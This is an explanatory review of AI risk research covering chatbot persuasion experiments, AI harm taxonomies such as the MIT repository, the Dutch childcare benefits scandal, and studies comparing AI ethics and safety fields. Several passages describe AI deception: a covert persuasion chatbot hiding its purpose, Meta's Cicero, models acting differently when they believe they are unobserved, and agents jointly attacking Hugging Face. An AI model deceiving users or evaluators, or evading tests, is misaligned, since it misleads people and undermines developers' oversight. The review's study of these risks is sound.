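People in these experiments had agreed to sit through a conversation about policy, which they rarely do with a chatbot at home. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks:

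- One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally.
- Another used an ordinary chatbot.
- The rest used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate.

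The covert chatbot's effect was tiny, most likely because people met too few of its arguments. The result doesn't show that secrecy weakens persuasion, because the two groups differed in how much argument they heard as well as in whether they knew the chatbot was trying to persuade them. The open conversation was devoted to the policy, while the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of chatbots that argue people out of conspiracy theories, varied the openness more directly. Telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. The only change that did was instructing the AI to argue without evidence.

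Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that reach is the main obstacle. The consultancy Vector Political told CBS News, in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, that it had sent more than 3 million text messages before the 2026 US midterm elections and had more than 35,000 conversations with voters, or roughly one for every 86 messages. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that political groups spent more than $187 million promoting nearly 300 AI-generated advertisements, mostly on the Republican side, and that the Democrats won easily. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the laboratory results have not carried over to the real world. That is probably true of large effects, but a landslide could easily hide small ones.

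None of these experiments measures how readily AI models deceive. Hackenburg and colleagues told their models to provide information, so the false claims may have been errors rather than deception. The covert chatbot in the eight-week experiment misled users about its purpose, but Velez and colleagues measured their attitudes to a policy. People can change their attitudes without forming false beliefs about the facts. Most US states do not require campaigns to tell voters that they are texting with an AI, so a voter may be mistaken about who is writing even when every argument is sound.

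The results also have little bearing on fraud. A scammer's victim needs to believe the story only until the money is gone, so it doesn't matter that the effect wears off within months. OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion looks more reasonable for mass political campaigns than for a single high-stakes conversation, the kind of situation Google DeepMind had in mind.

### Is today's deception an early form of the existential kind?

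Park and colleagues discuss scams, flattery and AI takeovers in a single survey. To read these as a progression, we would have to accept four claims: that current systems regularly produce false beliefs, that the cause would also lead more capable systems to mislead their developers, that the developers would fail to notice, and that an uncorrected system would then use its freedom to take control permanently.

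Deepfake fraud gives this argument almost no support. A more convincing fake face requires a better image generator, but the generator gains nothing when the victim pays. If such frauds doubled next year, we would learn something about criminals and banks, but not whether AI models conceal things from their makers.

Flattery is a better candidate, because training that rewards approval instead of truth could lead a model both to tell users what they want to hear and to show evaluators what they want to see. But a model could flatter users indefinitely without hiding any aim. Flattery needs only the current conversation, whereas hiding an aim throughout months of testing requires a lasting aim and some understanding of how the tests work.

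Cicero shows that deception can appear even when developers try to train for honesty. But Meta trained it to win a game that rewards betrayal, and Park and colleagues find it unsurprising that such games produce deceptive systems. *AI Deception* (2025) goes much further, stating that systems with enough capability and incentive "inevitably" deceive when outside conditions trigger it. Examples of systems that deceived cannot establish that deception is inevitable under those conditions.

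It is unclear whether developers would notice. Unlike the participants in persuasion experiments, they can repeat a test thousands of times and look inside the model. Park and colleagues distinguish truthfulness, which means that a model's statements are true, from honesty, which means that its statements match its internal picture of the world. Control depends on honesty, which is harder to measure. Training a model to be truthful can even make it better at deceiving, because it may gain a more accurate picture of the world. Bengio and colleagues add that training for true answers can accidentally reward deceptions that are harder to detect.

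The modest results of persuasion outside the laboratory are less reassuring here than they are for elections. A company decides whether to release a model at a particular moment, so a false impression has to last only until then. Tadepalli mentions another route to loss of control, in which an AI that cannot yet act in the world convinces people to act for it. Average effects are a poor guide to this risk. Suppose that a model talks to 100 million people and that one in a million would do something dangerous at its request:

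100,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 100 people

No opinion survey would detect a hundred people. But a hundred scattered strangers are far from controlling the world, and the argument still needs a reason to think that the model would ask them, that nobody would report it, and that governments and companies could not undo what they did.

The most direct evidence would come from comparing how models behave when they think they are being tested with how they behave when they think they are in real use. The case for a link would be stronger if a model regularly behaved worse when it thought it was unobserved, and weaker if it behaved equally well in both situations. Such comparisons become less reliable as models get better at recognising tests, because a test designed to look like real use may no longer fool them.

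## Sorting AI harms by who is hurt and how

Some taxonomies of AI harm classify it first by who was hurt and how, and only later by cause. This suits harms that have no obvious culprit and people who have a complaint, since someone refused a loan knows about the refusal long before anyone knows why the software recommended it.

### Six risk areas for language models

An influential early list came from the AI company DeepMind, before ChatGPT existed. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, describe 21 risks in six areas:

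- Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity: a model insults people, repeats stereotypes or works less well for some groups. Asked what a family is, for example, it describes only a married man and woman with children.
- Information hazards: a model reveals or correctly guesses sensitive information, such as a stranger's address that appeared in its training data.
- Misinformation harms: a model gives false or poor information, and a patient follows its bad medical advice.
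- Malicious uses: someone uses a model to cause harm, for instance by writing scams tailored to each victim.
- Human-computer interaction harms: the conversation itself creates the danger, as when a user trusts a humanlike chatbot and tells it secrets.
- Automation, access and environmental harms: widespread use benefits some people at the expense of others. A copywriter may lose work to a cheap machine substitute, for example.

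This list mixes what happens to victims with at least one cause, "malicious uses." Losing €1,000 to a scam and losing it by following a chatbot's mistaken advice are the same loss, but they belong in different areas. The mixture is useful in practice because Weidinger and colleagues also give the mechanism behind each area, which helps developers decide what to change.

Language models discriminate because developers train them to reproduce human writing accurately, and human writing contains prejudice. A model can therefore do what its training rewards and still cause harm. In one test that Weidinger and colleagues cite, OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 matched "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23% of cases. Some stereotypes show up only across many outputs. If a model writes a thousand fantasy stories and every villain is male, no single story is objectionable, so nobody is likely to report one to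 an incident database.

A 2022 version of the list renamed some of the areas. *The AI risk repository*, from MIT, started its own classification from that version, partly because other researchers often cited this line of work.

### Five kinds of sociotechnical harm

Language models are only one kind of AI. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks on algorithms of all kinds. They call the harms "sociotechnical" because these arise from the way software and society interact, and they sort them into five categories:

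| Category | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system reflects or reinforces unjust beliefs about a social group | A search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns mostly pictures of Black women |
| Allocative | A system withholds money, opportunities or information from disadvantaged groups | Software wrongly denies people welfare benefits |
| Quality of service | A system works less well for some groups | Speech recognition misunderstands people with a certain accent |
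| Interpersonal | Technology damages relations between people or communities | A man uses an app to track his former partner |
| Social system | Effects on a whole society make it less equal or less stable | Automation widens the gap between rich and poor |

Allocative and quality-of-service harms are easy to confuse. Suppose a bank's telephone system has trouble understanding a customer's accent. If she has to repeat herself six times, she has received worse service than other customers, which is a quality-of-service harm. If the system still fails to understand her and she misses the deadline for a loan, she has also lost an opportunity, which is an allocative harm.

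One event can involve several categories of harm, and Shelby and colleagues encourage readers to consider them together. They found more than one type of harm in about 80% of their sources. Considering the categories together makes sense for a designer trying to foresee problems, but is less helpful to anyone counting incidents.

The search that produced the categories also partly shaped them. Shelby and colleagues included "allocative harm" and "representational harm" among their search terms because both were already standard in the field, and both became headings. They acknowledge that their academic sources leave out the work of community campaigners and mostly reflect European views of the world. They also warn that a taxonomy can limit its users' imagination.

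### A list for the public

A parent whose benefit payments stop is unlikely to search for "allocative harm". Gavin Abercrombie and colleagues designed *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* for people like her. They argue that most taxonomies are for researchers and policymakers and are hard for anyone else to use, as Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) explain in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*. Their nine types of harm have more familiar names:

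| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | A company copies a singer's voice without permission |
| Physical | A self-driving car hits a pedestrian |
| Psychological | A teenager becomes dependent on a companion chatbot |
| Reputational | A chatbot falsely describes a man as a criminal |
| Financial and business | A faulty pricing tool ruins a small shop |
| Human rights and civil liberties | Police arrest the wrong person after a facial-recognition match |
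| Societal and cultural | Machine-written articles crowd out reliable ones |
| Political and economic | A fake recording of a candidate spreads before an election |
| Environmental | A data centre uses up a town's water |

The types overlap as much as those of Shelby and colleagues. The wrongful arrest could also damage the person's health and reputation. The overlap matters little to members of the public, who only need to recognise what has happened to them.

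All three schemes are clearer about how people are hurt than about who is hurt. Khan and Prithula separate the two questions by adding a second list, which covers everyone and everything that can suffer harm. It includes groups, companies, courts, animals, plants, oceans and the dead, whose reputation or digital remains someone could misuse.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands pays parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare. In 2013 the Dutch tax authority began using a model, trained on past applications, to score claims for the risk of error or fraud. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials examined the highest-scoring claims by hand, but the system gave them no reasons for the scores.

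Officials who suspected fraud could stop the payments and demand the money back. The tax authority read the law so strictly that a missing signature or a small unpaid fee could cost a family a whole year's benefit, and the country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019. Many families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes.

Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and the government has since recognised more than 40,000 as victims. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published its report, "Unprecedented Injustice", and the cabinet resigned the following month. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

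The model did not cause all of this. Some families came under suspicion because investigators were looking into their childminding agency, and people were responsible for the harsh repayment rule. It is unclear how many of the 40,000 parents the model selected, so it would be wrong to call them all victims of AI.

The five categories of Shelby and colleagues apply to the case as follows:

| Category | How it applies | Fit |
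|---|---|---|
| Allocative | Families lost a benefit they were entitled to and went into debt | Clear |
| Representational | The model treated foreign nationality as a sign of possible fraud | Clear |
| Quality of service | The model may have made more mistakes about foreign applicants, but parents did not use it themselves | Weak |
| Interpersonal | Debt and false accusations put families under severe strain | Partial |
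| Social system | Poor families became poorer, and many people lost trust in the state | Clear |

At least four of the nine types in the public taxonomy also apply: financial, psychological, political, and human rights. DeepMind's list covers only language models, so it does not strictly apply, but the case resembles the harms it lists under discrimination.

These labels help in deciding what the victims are owed. The Dutch government offered recognised victims a standard payment of €30,000. This partly makes up for the lost benefit, but it doesn't correct a model that flags foreigners as suspects.

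Schemes based on cause fit the case less well. It was not misuse, because the officials were trying to catch fraudsters, not to harm families. "Malfunction" is also a poor fit, because the model scored claims much as its designers intended. Structural risk is the closest fit, since politicians had demanded tougher action after a well-publicised benefit fraud in 2013, but that label leaves out the decision to include nationality.

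Schemes concerned with catastrophe leave the case out. The model was far simpler than the advanced systems that California's SB 53 covers, and no single incident killed or seriously injured more than 50 people. The International AI Safety Report 2026 has no obvious heading for the case either, because it omits bias.

### How a list depends on the way people make it

Lists of harms also vary with their sources. Rao and colleagues compared the harms that developers, researchers and journalists record. They collected about 460,000 model cards, the documents in which developers describe AI models on Hugging Face, as of July 2024. They took 967 risks identified by researchers from an older edition of the MIT repository, and 869 incidents of harm that had already happened from the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on news reports. A language model sorted the developers' risks and the incidents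 into the MIT categories, and people checked samples of the results.

These are the shares for five of the seven categories:

| Category | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
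| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about the two remaining categories, discrimination and toxicity (44%) and system failures and limitations (37%). These categories together made up about half of the recorded incidents. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation accounted for 15% of incidents, and Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers overlook malicious use.

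That conclusion is much stronger for developers than for researchers, whose 17% is not far below 22%. Even the developers' figure should be read cautiously, because only 14% of the model cards had a section on risks, and most of those sections were copies or unfilled templates. Rao and colleagues counted repeated risks each time they appeared, so the percentages partly measure which warnings people copy.

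The incident figures are not a neutral standard either, because gradual harms rarely make the news. Rao and colleagues therefore regard researchers' attention to socioeconomic harm as forward-looking, which seems fair.

News reports also miss much of what bothers ordinary users. To find it, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, collected 5.7 million Reddit posts, excluding comments, from January 2025 to June 2026. They used a language model to pick out about 575,000 that described AI harms. Without starting from an existing taxonomy, the model then extracted short descriptions of the problems, merged similar ones and organised the most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories.

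Two researchers then compared the Reddit list with the 24 subdomains of the MIT taxonomy. The list fully covered 13, partly covered eight and missed three: the concentration of power, environmental harm, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. Some posts mentioned these subjects, but too few to produce a category. More than 70% of the posts were about harm to the person writing, and one person can't easily trace a change in the climate or the distribution of power to a particular chatbot.

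The Reddit list also contains harms that the MIT taxonomy lacks. Delivery drivers complained about unpredictable pay algorithms, and office workers about managers who imposed AI tools without support. About 8,500 posts expressed grief over an AI companion that a company had changed or withdrawn. One user wrote, "My grief lives in a little corner of my heart". The number of these posts rose sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model, and again in February 2026, when it permanently retired the model.

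Rowe and colleagues offer their method as a way to spot new problems early, and it suits that purpose better than measuring how common those problems are. When they checked a sample of the posts the model had selected, about 30% did not describe AI harm. Nearly half of the full set involved general frustration with a product. Reddit's users are also more likely than the public to be young, male, American and highly educated.

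People can also be prompted to think of harms they have not experienced. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* by randomly dividing 45 people into three groups of 15. After a short lesson, everyone described at least two good and two bad uses of a health product, such as a device that listens for problems in the homes of people with dementia. One group began the task straight after the lesson. Another first read two stories about the product, one hopeful and one about harm. The third first discussed such stories with chatbots playing experts.

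Zhao and colleagues sorted the answers into 17 types of harm, taken from the work of Shelby and colleagues. They measured the variety of answers with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that belong to type i, and Σ means adding up the results for all the types. If every answer named the same type of harm, the entropy would be 0. If the answers were spread evenly over eight types, it would be 3, because 2³ = 8. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy therefore gives the number of equally common types that would produce the same variety:

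| Group | Harms named | Types named | Entropy | Equivalent number of equally common types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stories | 62 | 7 | 2.3 | 5 |
| Read stories | 69 | 10 | 2.9 | 8 |
| Discussed stories | 68 | 17 | 3.7 | 13 |

In the group without stories, 79% of answers concerned damage to health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, or privacy. Only the discussion group mentioned cultural harms or violence that technology makes easier. The three groups named similar numbers of harms, so the discussion group did not cover a wider range just because it named more harms.

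The difference is large, but the experiment had only 45 participants, most of them with technical backgrounds. The very high statistical confidence that Zhao and colleagues report probably comes more from resampling the same answers many times than from the strength of the evidence. The two people who sorted the answers agreed only moderately. Some participants may also have repeated harms that the chatbots had suggested, and a wider range of answers is not necessarily more accurate.

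### Can these lists include what has never happened?

The main objection to lists based on recorded harm is that they leave out anything unprecedented. No incident database contains an AI takeover, for example, because none has happened. On Reddit, human extinction appears mainly through the anxiety that the idea causes. Weidinger and colleagues included risks they only anticipated, and marked them as such, but they left out superintelligence and anything that depended on abilities several years away. That was reasonable in 2021, but five years later hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without any person intending it, and the attack doesn't clearly fit any of their six areas.

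A list organised by victim can avoid the gap that comes from relying on records. Khan and Prithula checked their taxonomy against the harms in 16 major works of science fiction as well as more than 1,500 real incidents. But a heading broad enough for extinction, such as "bodily harm and injury", also covers a broken arm, and it does not indicate how likely either is. The storytelling experiment is also only a partial answer, because its measure counted types of harm that researchers had already named and could not have registered a completely new one.

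Defenders of these lists can reply that the lists rest on evidence and on the testimony of the people affected. A recorded harm has a victim and often a sum of money attached, so others can check it. The people affected also notice things that experts overlook. Rowe and colleagues found that none of the expert taxonomies they reviewed had an equivalent of grief for a lost AI companion. In the Netherlands, parents and their lawyers protested for years before the parliamentary committee confirmed they were right.

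This is a good reason to trust what the lists contain, but not to think that a harm missing from them is unlikely. Testimony can also miss harms that have already happened, because people can't complain about AI unless they know it was involved. A Dutch mother in 2015 would have blamed the tax office, so a search for posts about AI would not have found her complaint.

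## How the taxonomies compare

People who classify AI risks often use one word for different problems. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to a government spying on its citizens. To find out how far the published frameworks for classifying AI risks agree, a team at MIT collected as many as it could and sorted the risks they list into common categories. By March 2026 its review, *The AI risk repository*, held 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

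### Building the MIT repository

In April 2024 the team searched a large database of academic research and seven collections of preprints (papers posted before peer review). It looked for English-language documents that mentioned AI together with words such as "taxonomy" or "framework" and "risk" or "harm". Reference lists and experts' suggestions brought the total to 17,288 records.

Two members of the team screened titles and abstracts with software that learns from each decision and moves the most promising records to the front of the queue. They planned to stop after 50 irrelevant records in a row, provided that they had screened enough of the total and had found four important papers they already knew about. One of the four failed to appear because the software had placed it several thousand records further down. When they switched to a different model, the paper appeared almost at once.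 The check worked, but it also showed that such software can rank a relevant document far down the queue, and the team left 9,343 records unscreened.

The team read 91 documents in full and kept 43. By December 2025 other people had recommended another 122, of which 31 qualified.

The inclusion rules affect the results. The team left out documents about a single industry or a single category of risk, so a paper only about unfair decisions would not qualify, however many kinds of unfairness it distinguished. Specialist research on discrimination therefore enters the repository mainly through general frameworks.

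Five people copied out the risks word for word, and three sorted them. The team discussed difficult cases, but only one person sorted each risk, so there is no measure of how often the sorters would agree. The team also acknowledges that it has not tested whether outsiders would use its categories consistently.

The team created the categories by trying to sort the risks with an existing taxonomy and revising it until every relevant risk had a place. It started with a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to classify causes, and with the 2022 version of DeepMind's list for language models to classify types of hazard and harm. DeepMind's list had no suitable place for AI systems failing to operate safely, attacks on the systems themselves, or competition between developers, so the team added them.

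The repository keeps growing, and a figure from it means little without a date. These totals come from *The AI risk repository* in its first edition, from the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), and from the 2026 paper:

| Edition | Frameworks | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | 777 |
| December 2024 | 56 | about 1,070 |
| April 2025 | 65 | more than 1,600 |
| December 2025, described in the March 2026 paper | 74 | 1,725 |

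Category numbers also vary. In the March 2026 paper, 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud, but the project's web page, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (MIT AI Risk Repository), reverses them. Merging two datasets by number could therefore count fraud as cyberattacks and weapons. The AI Incident Database, which has automatically generated MIT labels for real incidents, describes 23 subdomains, while the current edition has 24.

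### What causes the risks

The MIT causal taxonomy asks three questions about each risk. Who or what causes it (entity)? Is it an expected result of pursuing a goal (intent)? Does it occur before or after people start using the system (timing)? The team could answer these for 1,480 of the 1,725 risks. Most of the others gave too little information or did not describe a risk at all. The shares in the March 2026 edition are:

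| Question | First answer | Second answer | Other or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human: 38% | AI: 42% | 20% |
| Intent | Intentional: 35% | Unintentional: 35% | 30% |
| Timing | Before deployment: 13% | After deployment: 62% | 25% |

The most common combination, at 18% of risks, is a person intentionally causing harm with a deployed AI system. The second most common, at 14%, is a deployed AI system causing harm unintentionally.

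"Intentional" here refers to the expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so a coder can classify a risk as intentionally caused by an AI system without deciding whether the system has a mind. This makes the taxonomy usable for risks in which an AI pursues its own goals, about half of which (52%) the team coded as intentional.

The coders followed each author's wording, which matters a good deal when classifying the entity that causes a risk. "The model discriminates against women" names the AI as the cause, while "developers trained the model on biased data" names people, though both sentences could describe the same recruitment tool. Authors evidently prefer the first kind of sentence. The team attributed 71% of unfair discrimination risks to AI and only 13% to humans, although people choose the data. For fraud, the team attributed 81% of the risks to humans.

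These percentages therefore show where writers place the cause, but they are poor evidence of who is at fault. They are more useful for finding subjects on which writers disagree, such as the concentration of power. Of the descriptions of that risk, 35% present it as intentional and 33% as unintentional, while the rest leave the matter open. Whether companies seek dominance or drift into it matters in practice, because competition authorities treat a deliberate attempt to exclude rivals more severely than success in the market.

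### Seven domains and some rare risks

The MIT domain taxonomy sorts risks by the kind of hazard or harm. The team placed 1,506 risks in it, and these are the March 2026 shares:

| Domain | What it includes | Share of risks | Share of frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Biased decisions, hateful content | 14% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | Leaked data, attacks on AI systems | 13% | 67% |
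| Misinformation | Invented facts, loss of a shared reality | 5% | 47% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Propaganda, weapons, fraud | 16% | 73% |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance, loss of autonomy | 7% | 52% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Lost jobs, concentrated power, pollution | 19% | 77% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Unreliable systems, AI with conflicting goals | 26% | 78% |

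The domains look well covered, but their 24 subdomains are not. Half of the frameworks mention eight or fewer. The widest coverage is 20, in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*. Unfair discrimination appears in 63% of frameworks, and cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm in 60%. At the other end are:

- the welfare and rights of AI systems (3%, or two frameworks);
- risks from many AI systems interacting (7%);
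- unequal performance across groups (16%);
- pollution of the information ecosystem, such as filter bubbles that leave people without a shared picture of reality (16%).

According to the MIT coding, Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy of sociotechnical harms and Critch and Russell's taxonomy of societal-scale risks have no subdomains in common. Shelby and colleagues cover ten subdomains, including discrimination, privacy and overreliance, while Critch and Russell cover four, which are weapons, competition, weak governance and unreliable systems.

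### What the counts leave out

The repository counts how often people write about a risk. It doesn't estimate how likely a risk is or how much damage it would do, as the MIT team says. Toxic content accounts for 8% of the risks and AI systems pursuing their own goals for 7%, but these similar shares don't mean that the two are about equally dangerous.

The counts are also imperfect as a measure of attention, because they depend on how finely authors divide a subject. Compare the risks from interacting AI systems with those from competition between developers:

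| Subdomain | Share of risks | Share of frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Interacting AI systems | 3% | 7% |
| Competition between developers | 1% | 21% |

Interacting systems get about three times as much attention if we count risks rather than frameworks. Five frameworks supply all the entries on interacting systems, and one of them covers only that topic. The share of frameworks is the better guide for most purposes, because a single long list cannot change it much.

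Repetition affects both measures. The 74 frameworks include three by Laura Weidinger and her colleagues, from 2021, 2022 and 2023, and the first two cover 13 subdomains each. They are successive versions of a similar list but are counted separately. The MIT team also built its domain taxonomy from the 2022 version, so it is unsurprising that these papers fit the domains well.

Rarity is equally hard to interpret. The MIT team suggests that future frameworks pay more attention to interacting AI systems. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together, supports that advice, but the 7% figure alone does not, because it could mean either that most authors overlooked a serious danger or that they considered it and thought it minor.

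### Five areas rated by evidence and severity

The World Internet Conference's November 2026 survey of frontier AI (the most capable models and the systems built on them) tries to assess how serious risks are. It sorts risks into five areas by their main impact, though one incident may belong to several. It leaves out military uses, so a war that began because AI had weakened nuclear deterrence would fall outside its analysis.

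Its writers drew on safety tests of models, incident records and expert opinion. Their ratings, in shortened form, are:

| Area | Evidence | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and crime | Many incidents, with strong evidence of fraud and cyberattacks | Substantial harm, with incidents rising fast |
| Information integrity | Fake content continues to spread, and tools for detecting it are unreliable | Substantial harm that reaches more people |
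| Critical systems, such as hospitals and banks | More high-risk uses, with growing risks of failure and overreliance | Harm is increasing and could be significant |
| Social cognition and structure | Changes in work, education and thinking are still emerging | Limited so far, but it accumulates |
| Catastrophic and existential | Mostly capability tests and expert opinion | Some actual harm is emerging, and the potential consequences are severe |

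The ratings are verbal and mix several things. "More high-risk uses" describes how widely people have adopted AI in critical systems, not how good the evidence of harm is. The severity column combines past harm with potential harm. Separating the two would have been clearer, because the catastrophic area ranks low on past harm and highest on potential harm. There is also no column for probability.

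The evidence on slow social change shows why such ratings are difficult. The survey cites a Bank of Korea finding that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, with industries highly exposed to AI accounting for 268,000 of the lost jobs. But employment among people in their fifties rose in the same industries, and the Bank could not separate the effect of AI from other changes in hiring. Experiments can establish causes more firmly. In one with nearly 1,000 high-school students, an AI tutor that gave away answers improved practice results, but after the researchers removed it, those students scored about 17% lower in examinations than students who had never used it. However, the survey's concern is a general decline in independent judgment, which is much broader than performance in a mathematics examination.

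Urgency gets no rating by area. The survey's writers judge it for each situation, from the harm already occurring, the speed at which it spreads and the time left to intervene. They combine this with the potential consequences, which depend on how far the harm reaches, how long it lasts and whether anyone can reverse it:

| Situation | Priority |
|---|---|
| Urgent, with fairly local effects | Respond quickly and stop the harm spreading |
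| Less urgent, with widespread effects that build up | Monitor over the long term and adjust early |
| Urgent, with widespread effects that are hard to reverse | Test before deployment and keep the means to intervene |
| Less urgent, with local effects that are easy to correct | Manage routinely and review from time to time |

It makes sense to judge situations rather than whole areas, because a single area can contain very different situations. Misuse includes both a wave of phishing emails and a model that could help someone make a pathogen, but only the phishing can reasonably be addressed after release.

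The survey sets no numerical thresholds for urgency or consequences, so two governments could place the same situation in different rows. They would also have to place it before knowing how it turns out. The Dutch tax authority's model for detecting benefit fraud illustrates the difficulty, although it was much too simple to count as frontier AI. In 2013 an official would probably have called it routine, since people examined the highest-scoring claims by hand and a wrong decision was, in theory, easy to correct. The periodic review that the survey recommends for routine cases would have helped only if the reviewers had asked how many families were losing their benefits.

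### Two research fields, two taxonomies

The MIT team combined the categories from existing taxonomies into one scheme. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) keeps two schemes separate to compare AI ethics with AI safety. Kasirzadeh is the philosopher who signed both of the rival 2023 statements.

They collected 3,555 papers published up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers are the complete proceedings of the field's two main conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they took the 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

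The researchers drew up a taxonomy of risks for each field, with 60 detailed categories for ethics and 56 for safety. One researcher then read the papers' titles and abstracts in random order and gave each paper up to three categories, first from its own field's taxonomy and later from the two combined. If an ethics paper received a safety category in the second round, the fields overlapped on that risk.

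Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh highlight seven risks that both fields study, though usually from different sides:

| Shared risk | Typical concern in AI ethics | Typical concern in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that nobody can explain | People cannot understand or act on a decision about them | Developers cannot monitor or control what happens inside a model |
| Wrongly specified systems | People and AI misunderstand each other | Designers misjudge what a system does or should do |
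| Poor benchmarks and results that others cannot reproduce | Tests miss unfair outcomes | Tests miss dangerous abilities or weak performance |
| Weak governance | Nobody is accountable | Systems are unreliable |
| Secrecy about training data | The data may include stolen or abusive material | The data affect what a model memorises and can do |
| Conditions that differ from the training data | Decisions become unfair | Performance gets worse |
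| Malicious use | People give AI systems unethical commands | Attackers get round a model's safeguards |

Other risks belong almost entirely to one field. Only ethics researchers paid much attention to software that manages workers, data collection without consent, the unequal effects of climate damage, and people's inability to challenge automated decisions. Safety researchers were largely alone in studying outsiders who tamper with an AI system's reward signals, and AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves or collude with one another. Only they worried that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

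A further analysis asked whether papers discuss the other field's positions. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, read the 3,536 papers whose full text was available and gave each two scores from 1 to 4. Engagement measures how directly a paper deals with the other field's arguments or with the tensions between the fields. Integration measures how far it brings their concerns together. Treating scores below 3 as low gives four groups:

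| Group | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |

95.4% of the papers neither engaged substantively with the tensions between ethics and safety nor combined the two fields' concerns. The papers in the coexistence group also scored low on engagement, so only 91 papers (2.6%) dealt directly with the other field's views. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's framing outright (1.48% against 0.34%), while safety papers were more likely to combine the two fields' concerns.

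Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define "disengagement" as a deliberate refusal, but their scores cannot show whether a paper meets that definition. A paper about a new way to measure bias in mortgage lending has no particular reason to discuss AI takeover, and it would score low on both scales even if its author cared deeply about extinction. The 95.4% is better understood as evidence of specialisation, though some of that specialisation may be hostile.

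The coding by risk supports this milder reading. Even among disengaged papers, 17% of the categories assigned to ethics papers came from the safety taxonomy, and 28% of those assigned to safety papers came from the ethics taxonomy. Researchers who never mention each other often work on related problems. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one community. This is consistent with the overlap in topics because their figure measures co-authorship.

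### How far to trust the scores

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the language model's scores against their own on 272 papers: the 172 that it had first placed outside the disengaged group, and 100 disengaged papers chosen at random. They report the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If two raters agreed on 80% of papers and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa would be (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

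Agreement between the researchers and the model was mediocre at first, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. The researchers then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores if they found the reasons convincing, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. Because the revised scores were not independent of the model's, the initial figures better indicate how consistently two separate readers would apply the scales.

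The main result would hold even if a fair number of labels were wrong. If all 100 disengaged papers in the sample were labelled correctly, an error rate of up to about 3% could still easily go undetected. That rate would mean about 100 mislabelled papers among the 3,364 that the model first labelled disengaged. Moving them to the other groups would increase those groups from 163 papers to about 260, or 7% of the collection, so more than nine papers in ten would still be disengaged. The split among the three small groups is much less certain, since moving ten papers would change it noticeably.

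The kappa scores don't cover the risk categories, which one person assigned and nobody checked independently, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge. They also left out work published under the label "sociotechnical AI safety", which tries to bring social science into safety research. That kept the two collections distinct, but it removed some of the papers most likely to connect the fields, so the true share of disengaged work is probably a little lower.

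### Four cases under five schemes

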